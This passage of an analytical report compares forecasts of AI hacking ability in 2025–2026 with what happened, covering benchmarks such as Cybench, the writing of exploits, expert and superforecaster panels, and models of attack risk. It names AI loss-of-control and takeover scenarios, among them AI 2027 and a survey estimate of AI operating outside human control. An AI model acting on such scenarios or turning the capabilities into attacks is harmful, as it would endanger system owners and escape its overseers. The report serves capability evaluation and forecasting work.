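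By autumn the numbers had grown further. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, as saying that Linux developers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in a single month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used such flaws. Horne attributed the danger to the scale at which AI could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses, and said that AI had not invented new ways to attack. That fits the view that more vulnerabilities were being found because AI was used more widely, as well as because models had improved.

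Better evidence of a jump in this skill came in September with GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can discover zero-days. Irregular gave Sol and GPT-6 Astra the same challenges, so an increase in the number of searches can't explain why GPT-6 Astra did so much better at every level below elite. But the challenges also require a model to use the flaws it finds, so some of the gain may have come from better exploits.

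### Which skills had been improving in plain view

Earlier results had already suggested most of what models achieved on short hacking exercises in 2026. Mythos Preview completed 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Between that date and its evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reported that the best models could often complete apprentice-level tasks and occasionally those that call for ten years' experience. It also noted that success on Irregular's hard tasks had risen from near zero to roughly 60%.

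AISI made the same distinction in April. It called the capture-the-flag results "continued improvement" and used "significant improvement" only for its multi-step attacks. Progress in finding vulnerabilities was also mostly continued improvement, at least until September, since Opus 4.6 had found hundreds of zero-days before Mythos Preview appeared.

The clearest jump in April was in writing exploits. Models also improved faster than before at completing long attacks, but the gain amounted to months of progress, less than the completion counts suggest. In July AISI still ranked the April results among the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing in 2023. The autumn jump was in breaking into a network with no planted weakness, which seems to have required models to do their own research.

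AISI warned in April that tests without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart, and it planned new ranges with hardened networks, monitoring and live responses to attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also said that capture-the-flag tasks might be close to saturation and called for tests with active defenders. Hardening kept the tests difficult for less time than AISI expected. Zero Energy had a hardened network but no live responses, so the Astra models have not yet faced the harder test that AISI described in April.

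## Written forecasts of scores and events

Scores on capture-the-flag tasks had been rising for at least a year before Mythos Preview, and several hundred people had written forecasts of how far they would rise. Unlike most of the remarks made in April 2026, those forecasts are dated and numerical, and they come from a known group of people.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to the public, ran the survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents.

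The respondents were volunteers, most of whom had heard of the survey on X or through AI Digest's newsletter. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, found that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Few groups were more inclined to expect fast progress, so where their forecasts were too low, most officials and security staff had probably expected even less.

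For one question, forecasters predicted the best score by the end of 2025 on the original 40 tasks of Cybench, a public capture-the-flag benchmark. The organisers gave the best score at the time as 35%. The median forecast was 62%, or about 25 tasks, and the result was 82%.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
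| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = expert reference solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Cybench was the largest miss, though it stands out less than Epoch AI's summary suggests. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on a result of 66.3%, but later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the error. The FrontierMath forecast was very accurate, but partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 did far better on FrontierMath than any earlier model. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it, and the two errors largely cancelled out.

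The 82% is the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who took the survey, notes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic had set up 39 of the 40 tasks and the model solved 32 of them. Counting the missing task as a failure would lower the score only to 80%.

Most of the people who stated their uncertainty had allowed for the 20-point miss. Of the 345 people who answered the Cybench question, 130 gave a usable 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell inside 70% of those ranges, so only 39 people were clearly surprised. The group was somewhat overconfident about Cybench, since perfectly calibrated forecasters' ranges would contain the result 80% of the time over many questions.

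Much of the error seems to have come from one model, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a few weeks before the deadline. TakeoverBench, a site that tracks scores, lists 38% for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August, and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September. On those figures, the median forecast looked too high until Opus 4.5 came out. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because testers give models different tools and different numbers of attempts.

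### Why the Cybench forecasts were too low

A few dozen respondents explained their answers, and Epoch AI guessed at two main reasons from what they wrote. Some had not extended the trend in scores and only remarked that the tasks looked hard. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model that does well on a hacking test attracts scrutiny.

Companies instead publicized their models' scores. Anthropic advertised the "striking improvement" of Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench in a post about how useful the model could be to defenders. Because the question could only count reported scores, a respondent who expected models to reach 80% but expected nobody to report it would have given a lower forecast. Part of the 20-point miss therefore came from misjudging what would be reported rather than how well models could hack.

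A third cause was the outdated starting score in the survey materials. The organisers gave 35%, not knowing when they wrote the question that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already tested OpenAI's o1 and found a score of 45%. The median respondent forecast a gain of 27 points over the 35%. The same gain from 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. Some respondents may have known the higher figure or ignored the starting point, so this is closer to an upper limit on the effect of the outdated score.

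By May 2025 there was good reason to raise the forecast. On OpenAI's set of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, o1 had scored 23%, o3 58%, and Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, 70%. Binksmith and colleagues wrote that month that they expected o3 and Deep Research to beat o1 on Cybench "by a considerable margin".

Some individuals did better than the median. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413 overall, and that they did particularly well on Cybench. One did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, and in each case they had predicted too much progress. This suggests that their success on Cybench, the one benchmark where the crowd's forecast was far too low, came more from a general tendency to expect fast progress than from special insight into hacking.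 The group named only staff who had agreed to it, which may make its record look better than it was.

Cotra, who finished third, registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, before o3, and overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. So forecasts as high as the eventual Cybench score were not odd among well-informed people a year earlier.

### A forecast about OpenAI's risk rating

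The survey also asked whether OpenAI would report a model whose cybersecurity risk before safeguards was "medium" or higher, on a scale from low to critical. The median forecast was 60%. OpenAI did report one, so the surprisal was only 0.7 bits.

But the event happened early, when Deep Research reached "medium" before OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. A forecaster who gave it a 60% chance over the year, with the same risk each month, would have given it only about 20% by the end of March. Respondents were right about the direction but probably expected it to take longer.

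A company's rating of its own model is a weak measure of ability, because the company chooses the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the scale. OpenAI rewrote its scale, and the new version has no "medium" level. The survey also asked for probabilities only for the bottom of the scale, not for "critical", the level that GPT-6 Astra reached less than two years later.

### The AI 2027 hacking forecast

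In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within three years. Its supplement *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives numbers for the hacking ability of the leading American company, which the scenario calls OpenBrain.

| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (estimate) | 40% | 10 minutes |
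| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours |
| April 2027 | – | 24 hours |
| August 2027 | – | 400 hours |
| December 2027 | – | 200,000 hours |

Dean projected the Cybench scores by fitting a logistic curve, the S-shape that benchmark scores often follow over time. The forecast for December 2025 came within two points of the published result. Some survey respondents had neglected this kind of extrapolation, but Dean also had three months more evidence than the respondents and a higher starting point.

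An AI has a hacking horizon of T if it solves half of the hacking tasks that would take a top professional team of five time T. To convert Cybench results to this measure, Dean started with the times of the fastest team in each competition, which ranged from two minutes to 25 hours. Competition problems are always solvable, whereas real attackers follow false trails. Dean assumed that a team would typically have to try about five approaches on a real target, each taking as long as the one that works, so he divided the competition times by five. An AI that solves everything on Cybench, including the 25-hour task, therefore has a horizon of five hours.

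Dean's projected horizon doubles about every 5.2 months in 2025 and every 4.6 months in 2026. These rates are close to Peters's mid-2025 estimate of five months and AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months. Neither estimate existed in April 2025, and AISI's first published doubling time, eight months later, was much longer. Dean's forecast was therefore the best public guide to the pace of growth for most of 2025. From the end of 2026, the projected doubling time falls to less than two months and finally to about two weeks. These later figures are based on the assumption that AI is rapidly speeding up AI research, and the accuracy of the early figures is not evidence for that assumption.

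### Where the definitions get in the way

Four of Dean's conditions make the forecast hard to compare directly with events. The forecast covers the best model inside a company, which outsiders can't test. The model gets ten submissions per task and is told after each one whether it was correct. It must cost no more than people would for the same work. The horizon is the time a five-person team would need, while AISI and Lyptus, the Australian non-profit, measure the time a single expert needs.

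The first two conditions mean that Dean's forecast of 80% for December 2025 was probably too low. Opus 4.5 was already on sale by then, so any stronger model inside a company would have scored at least as well, and ten attempts help any model that sometimes fails. The forecast of 100% for December 2026 came true early. *Cybench*, an online reference page that reproduces Anthropic's figures for 35 of the tasks, lists single-attempt scores of 89% for Opus 4.5 and 100% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

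Other accounts differ about which model was first to solve all of Cybench. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 needed repeated tries to solve every task and that Mythos Preview did not. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, credits Mythos Preview as the first model to complete every task. Since Dean allowed ten tries, the forecast date was at least eight months too late on either account, and perhaps ten. By Dean's conversion, completing Cybench also implies a five-hour horizon, so that part of the forecast would have come true equally early.

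Lyptus's measurements make the forecast look better. Two months into 2026, Dean's curve gives a horizon of 67 minutes for a team of five. Dean multiplies team time by five to get working hours, so this equals 5.6 hours for one person. Lyptus found 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The lower figure is about four months behind the forecast and the higher one about four months ahead. The larger token budget is probably closer to Dean's definition, since ten million tokens would usually cost less than an hour of five experts' time.

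AISI's simulated company attack, "The Last Ones", supports the view that the forecast was too slow. The attack would take one person 20 hours, or Dean's team of five four hours if the work divides evenly. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed it in most attempts, but Dean's curve doesn't reach four hours until November 2026, about seven months after Anthropic announced the model. One simulated network with no defenders can't establish a horizon, and a team of five may not finish five times as fast as one person. Still, three of the four comparisons suggest the forecast was too slow, by months rather than years.

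Dean gave single numbers without ranges and said only that many of them were highly uncertain, so nobody can calculate how much Mythos Preview should have surprised Dean. Still, someone who took the forecast seriously in April 2025 would have been less surprised a year later than someone who relied on AISI's eight-month doubling time.

### Official assessments

Governments also made predictions, though mostly in words. In May 2025 the NCSC published an assessment of how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027. British intelligence assessments use set phrases for ranges of probability, so some of the NCSC's judgements can be scored. It judged that AI would almost certainly (a probability of 95% or more) keep making parts of hacking operations more effective and efficient. This was right, but it would have been right even if models had improved half as fast.

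The NCSC made a riskier forecast that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely (roughly a 25–35% chance) before 2027 and that skilled hackers would have to stay involved. The Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025 fits this forecast, since people still did part of the work.

Mythos Preview's success on AISI's range shows that the ability to chain a long attack together arrived sooner than a reader of the NCSC's assessment would have guessed. It doesn't refute the NCSC's judgement, which concerned attacks by real hackers, because the range was a simulation. People could also disagree about what counts as "advanced", and in any case an event given a 30% chance would carry only 1.7 bits of surprise.

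The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, appeared in February, two months before the Mythos announcement. It described AI systems as good at finding vulnerabilities but unreliable at long, multi-stage attacks, because they lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. That was a fair account of the published evidence, and it identified the weakness that Mythos Preview partly overcame. For the period to 2030, the report treated a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible, so no result in 2026 could have contradicted that forecast.

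Surveys of executives were vaguer still. In the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity outlook for 2026, 94% of respondents expected AI to be the most significant driver of change in the field that year. A respondent could give that answer whether they expected models to find a dozen zero-days or ten thousand.

### Warnings from the developers

OpenAI's December 2025 warning was the most specific from any developer before April 2026. The company reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag tasks had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. It expected scores to keep rising, so it was planning as though each new model could reach "High", the second-highest level on its revised scale. A model at that level can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions.

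The event was well defined, and the warning came true quickly. As a precaution, OpenAI began treating GPT-5.3 Codex as "High" in February 2026. But the warning included no probability, and OpenAI itself decided when a model had reached that level. The capture-the-flag trend was more informative. Scores had risen 49 points in three months, so a reader could expect models to saturate such tests early in 2026, as they did with Cybench.

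In autumn 2025, around the release of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that AI's effect on cybersecurity might be at an inflection point. That statement can't be scored because it gives no quantity or date. The company's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 is more useful as evidence. In it, Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated its cyber tests and showed signs of abilities the company had expected to see only later. This was a mild admission of surprise, two months before the Mythos announcement, about a model that few people outside the field remember as a shock. It also slightly supports Friedman's unsourced claim that Anthropic had not expected its models to get so good so fast.

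The draft announcement that leaked in March 2026 gave the public advance notice of a model that already existed. It was therefore not a forecast, though it is also sometimes cited as one.

### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January, ten weeks before the Mythos announcement. The AI Futures Project described the survey as covering benchmark scores, revenues, uplift (how much AI speeds up people's work) and public opinion, and did not single out cybersecurity.

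One of its questions is about the doubling time of METR's software time horizon. The public copy on Manifold, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, calculates this by fitting a line to the record-setting models of the preceding 12 months. Another question, copied on Manifold as *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?*, is about a test of AI research. Both stay open until the end of December, and neither measures hacking.

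In January, it would have been hard to write a good forecasting question about AI hacking. Cybench was within weeks of saturation, and ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which later showed the jump in writing exploits, did not come out until after April. Even in June, Epoch AI could not identify an unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. As a result, there are almost no written forecasts for writing exploits, the skill that improved most abruptly. The record is fullest for capture-the-flag tasks, where progress was steadiest.

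The nearest substitute is a forecast of general ability. On 14 January Cotra published median forecasts for the end of 2026, including a software time horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of roughly 40 hours or more. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra already considered the software forecasts much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is near the 80th percentile of the January forecast, so it was higher than expected but not shocking.

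Cotra also forecast that the best score on Epoch AI's general index would continue its existing trend, rising from 154 to 169 over the year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five to six months before the best score would have reached that level at the rate Cotra assumed.

Epoch AI's cyber index uses a comparable scale, so the same forecast can serve as a proxy for one about hacking. Someone who assumed in January that hacking ability would keep pace with general ability would have expected a score of about 158 by early April and 165 by late September. Mythos Preview scored 165 in April, between five and six months early. Epoch AI has revised its scores since January, which could change that estimate by about a month.

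## Panels of security experts and superforecasters

One of the few forecasts about writing exploits that give a date comes from a small survey that began in July 2025, nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) when AI would enable ordinary hackers to write the most dangerous kind of exploit. The median answer was 2031 among the experts and 2029 among the superforecasters.

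Halstead and Righetti work at GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance. They ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict and how they can improve.

### What the panel had to predict

The survey was about worms, malicious programs that spread from one computer to the next by themselves. In 2017 the worms WannaCry and NotPetya encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $1 billion and $10 billion. Both worms used exploits that America's National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. The attacks came within two months of the leak, which is one reason why Halstead and Righetti consider exploits of this quality the main obstacle to new worms. They call an exploit "elite" if it meets four conditions:

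- It infects a computer without the user doing anything.
- It lets the attacker run any code from a distance.
- It gives the attacker an administrator's powers or more.
- It works against more than 10 million systems.

AI reaches "Elite Exploit Uplift" when a study shows that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, given the strongest models and three months of full-time work, can find the necessary vulnerabilities and write elite exploits for them. A moderately skilled hacker is one person who is broadly capable in information security and can run an operation of several weeks on up to $10,000. The full definition places the study at the end of 2025 because respondents also estimated how much this ability would raise the risk of worms in 2026. For those estimates, they assumed that anyone could download the models and that the models had no safeguards.

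Halstead and Righetti's summary gives the medians as 2031 and 2029, but a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030 for the answers collected in July and August 2025. Respondents probably did not move their dates forward when Halstead and Righetti surveyed them again in December and January, because those questions covered only how capable and how willing attackers were. Both medians are exactly one year later in the chapter, so the two passages may count years differently (the end of 2029 is also the start of 2030), or one may contain an error. Either way, the panel expected the event years after Mythos Preview.

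### Why the forecast has no outcome yet

Halstead and Righetti write that both medians "now appear conservative", meaning too late. During the survey, models were good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them, and Mythos Preview changed that within months. But they don't think AI has met their definition, because no company had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. They add that an open-weight model of the same strength might meet it.

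The exploits that Anthropic reported also fall short of "elite". One gave full control of servers running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by a user, but FreeBSD runs on too few machines to meet the threshold of 10 million systems. Eight others gave an attacker the highest privileges on Windows, but only if the attacker already had some access to the computer. Anthropic's specialists produced all of these with very large computing budgets, so they are weak evidence of what a lone hacker could do in three months.

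The forecast is about the result of a study of people, so tests of a model working alone can't show whether it was right. Those tests are still suggestive, because a model that writes powerful exploits by itself should also help a hacker write them.

Even if a study had met the definition by December 2026, the panel's surprise would have been moderate. Suppose a forecaster in August 2025 had a median of mid-2031 for the event and gave it the same chance of arriving each month if it hadn't already arrived. The forecaster would have given it about a 15% chance of arriving by December 2026, so the surprisal would be 2.8 bits. With a median of mid-2029, the chance would be about 21% and the surprisal 2.2 bits. Halstead and Righetti's medians don't show what any respondent thought about 2026, so these figures show only that a median five years away doesn't rule out an early arrival.

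Forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help people in a biology trial, which is another reason for caution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial in which some people attempted laboratory tasks with language models and others with only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of the people with models to succeed at the core tasks, but only 5% did. For people with only the internet, the forecast was 12% and the result was 7%.

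In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts and superforecasters underestimated the models' own abilities. They predicted that models would need until 2030 to reach certain worrying abilities, but models reached some of them within months of the survey. If hacking follows the same pattern, models could be well ahead of the panel's expectations while Elite Exploit Uplift still arrives close to the forecast date. The comparison is imperfect because a model can write and test an exploit itself but can't do physical laboratory work, so a hacker may need to contribute much less than a laboratory worker.

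### A larger panel and the METR forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which has asked the same people new questions every month since summer 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public who answer the same questions. The experts are mostly AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, not security specialists.

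The LEAP forecast closest to the Mythos announcement is about software. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists predicted the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model would complete 80% of the time on METR's benchmark by the end of 2026. They also predicted when a model would reach eight hours. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

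| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Median date for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos Preview. If the horizon had grown steadily from 1.5 hours to the experts' forecast of 3.4, it would have reached 3 hours 6 minutes in early December, about seven months later. Anthropic had announced the model two weeks before the survey opened, so panellists only had to guess how well an existing model would do.

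The forecasts were too low partly because experts and superforecasters both implied almost exactly the seven-month doubling time that METR had published in March 2025. Models since late 2024 had been doubling their time horizons about every 4.2 months. Extrapolating from those models alone would have given a much higher forecast of six hours by the end of 2026.

The median forecasts for the end of 2026 will almost certainly prove too low. Before Mythos Preview, METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, eight times the best 80% horizon at the time. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about a working week. If the same ratio holds, its 80% horizon is about five hours, though this estimate is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

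The experts' two medians are also hard to reconcile. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 would take more than three years per doubling, after a year in which they expected a doubling every seven months. Some may have expected progress to slow sharply. Others may have allowed for the chance that METR would stop measuring or that models would never reach eight hours, either of which would make the median date later without affecting the forecast for the end of 2026. A panel's dates and scores can therefore suggest different rates of progress.

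LEAP surveys the same panellists repeatedly, so it also shows how much their views change. In the summer of 2025 they estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies, with credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered again in the spring of 2026 mostly raised their estimates. The average rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, compared with 0.07 for the public. This is only a small sign that the year's progress exceeded their expectations, because 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and the change reflects nine months of news on every aspect of AI, not only hacking.

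### Whether forecasters missed hacking by more than other fields

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress before LEAP. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about several global dangers and debated their answers. In a September 2025 report on the tournament's short-term accuracy, the institute found that both groups had expected too little progress on benchmarks of competition mathematics, exam questions and reading comprehension.

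Superforecasters did worse than experts. They gave the actual outcome on the mathematics benchmark a 9.3% chance, and experts gave it 21.4%. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July, and experts gave it 8.6%. The surprisals for the medal are 5.4 bits for superforecasters and 3.5 bits for experts, higher than those for Elite Exploit Uplift would be if a study had confirmed it by December 2026.

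Experts also underestimated progress in programming by years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a LEAP survey from November and December 2025 about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

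A reader's comment on that report points out that the number rests on only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, two more than the four best earlier models had solved between them. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would have about a 5% chance of solving five or more out of 15. The result is therefore decent evidence that the forecast was too low, but weak evidence that models had made five years of progress in a few weeks.

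The gap was even larger in mathematics. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' report gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI's agents had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, that month. If the 60% is spread evenly as above, the chance of this happening by then was about 6%, or 4 bits of surprisal.

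*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026 by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. That error is about three times the 20-point miss on Cybench in AI Digest's survey for 2025. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies had passed that by July.

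Some of this one-sidedness comes from timing. A forecast that models will reach some ability in 2030 can prove too late at any time before then, but it can't prove too early until 2030 ends. So most of the long-range forecasts from 2025 that had an outcome by 2026 were underestimates. Organisers are also more likely to publicise a forecast that has already proved too late than one that still looks reasonable.

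Questions with near deadlines avoid the timing problem. AI Digest's survey asked about scores at the end of 2025, and the largest of its five benchmark misses was on hacking. Panels have no comparable result for hacking. The evidence therefore doesn't show that security experts predicted AI progress in their field worse than mathematicians and programmers did in theirs. The largest confirmed misses by panels are in mathematics and programming, but panels also asked about those fields more often and with questions that could be checked.

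### Who answers, and how organisers ask

Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people. In the summer of 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts replied, though two of the experts answered a shorter version. In the winter, 13 superforecasters replied again but only four experts did. If the eight summer experts had been a random sample of their profession, the profession's median would lie between their second-lowest and second-highest answers about 93% of the time, and those answers could be many years apart. With a random sample of four, even the full range of answers would contain that median only 87.5% of the time.

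The experts weren't a random sample either. Halstead and Righetti recruited people who were available and easy to reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts of the report. Respondents received about $700 on average, but nobody would score most of their answers, and they had no chance to discuss them with each other.

A security expert who writes exploits knows how hard the work is but may not know how fast AI models are improving. An AI researcher may have the opposite problem. The available results don't show that security experts, AI researchers or superforecasters are reliably the most accurate. Superforecasters were less accurate than experts on the tournament's AI benchmarks, but more accurate than virologists and biosecurity experts on the laboratory trial, and closer than experts to METR's results in the spring of 2026.

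The way a question is asked can change the answer by a factor of ten. Halstead and Righetti asked about the damage from worms in 2026 in two ways, both assuming no further progress in AI. In one, respondents estimated the probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, from which Halstead and Righetti calculated an expected loss of $2.4 billion for the median expert and about $1 billion for the median superforecaster. In the other, respondents divided their probabilities among bands of total damage, one of which ran from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Respondents could correct the resulting totals, but the medians were still roughly $15 billion for experts and $10 billion for superforecasters. Halstead and Righetti considered these implausibly high, since past worms suggest a figure nearer $1 billion a year.

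The trillion-dollar band probably accounts for much of the difference. The median superforecaster gave it a probability of 0.1%, and 0.1% of even $1 trillion is $1 billion, as much as the whole estimate from the other question. Few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but choosing one over the other changes this estimate by at least $900 million a year.

Panels can also disagree because they are predicting different things. In the spring survey, LEAP's median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The definition required AI to outperform highly skilled people in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners in which 63% of respondents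 expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032. Some of the 18-year gap may reflect real disagreement, but LEAP's demanding definition could explain much of it.

In LEAP's version, AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it has, so respondents must predict other panellists' opinions as well as AI progress. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers had already objected to how the institute presented an earlier question of this kind, and the institute revised its report.

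A precise definition can narrowly exclude an important event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that LEAP panellists, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026, gave a median estimate of 2030 for when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. That didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. Elite Exploit Uplift could similarly remain unmet long after hackers have such help, because nobody has run the study.

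### What medians hide

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked practitioners for the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, but answers clustered at the two extremes, and the middle half ranged from 15% to 75%. Reporting only the median would miss that many respondents thought loss of control unlikely and many others thought it likely.

Murphy and colleagues found that, across all the questions in their report, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from individuals' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. When a panel's answers are spread that widely, some members will be close to almost any outcome. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a quarter of the superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030, nearly double the median expert's figure. For them, a score of 33% in early 2026 was unremarkable. The median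 expert may therefore have been surprised when these superforecasters were not.

LEAP's May and June survey and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey both covered cyber risk, but respondents answered after the Mythos announcement. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues began writing their questions in January 2026 and surveyed more than a hundred security practitioners from 30 April to 15 July. The practitioners were optimistic about AI as a tool for defence but expected attackers to benefit first. If the survey had gone out in January, it would have recorded what they expected before Mythos Preview.

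LEAP's panellists made a forecast that can be checked against the FBI's figures for 2026. Reported losses from cybercrime were nearly $21 billion in 2025, double the 2022 figure. The median expert predicted $25 billion for 2026 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. At the growth rate of the previous three years, losses would reach about $27 billion. So even after Mythos Preview, experts expected losses to rise faster than before only in the rapid-progress scenario. Many of them thought the main cause would be deception, such as deepfakes and personalised fraud messages, which has little to do with writing exploits.

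### From benchmark scores to attack risk

Knowing that a model scores 80% on Cybench doesn't tell a bank how much more it should spend on security. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to bridge that gap by asking experts what a given score would mean for real attacks. They built models of nine types of attack, each with four factors:

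expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by 50%, the damage rises about fivefold, to $51 million, because the increases multiply. Errors multiply too, so an expert who is off by a factor of two on all four numbers, in the same direction, is off by a factor of 16 on the total.

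For one type of attack, Murray and colleagues used a modified Delphi process, a method for collecting expert judgments in rounds. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for models that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark built around rewards for finding real software flaws. A facilitator then led a discussion of their differences, and the experts estimated again. Murray and colleagues combined the answers by drawing thousands of random values from each expert's range and calculating the damage each time, which gave a spread of possible totals.

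The discussion can expose misunderstandings and bring in facts that only one person knew. It can also lead people to adopt a confident colleague's view, so agreement in the final round doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate. In this case, the experts still disagreed considerably. Their estimates varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Estimates also varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the experts disagreed most about the strongest models.

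This kind of panel predicts what would follow if models reached a given score, not when they will reach it. This makes it possible to separate surprise about AI's abilities from surprise about the harm. Someone could have been surprised by Mythos Preview's exploits and still have correctly predicted how many attacks would follow.

Murray and colleagues' choice of benchmarks made their estimates less useful in 2026. In seven of the nine attack types, they estimated that the AI of 2025 already increased the risk, and they predicted a further large rise once AI could do every task on the benchmarks. Because Cybench is saturated, that part of the method gives Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same risk rating, despite the gap in their ability to write exploits.

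### Language models as simulated experts

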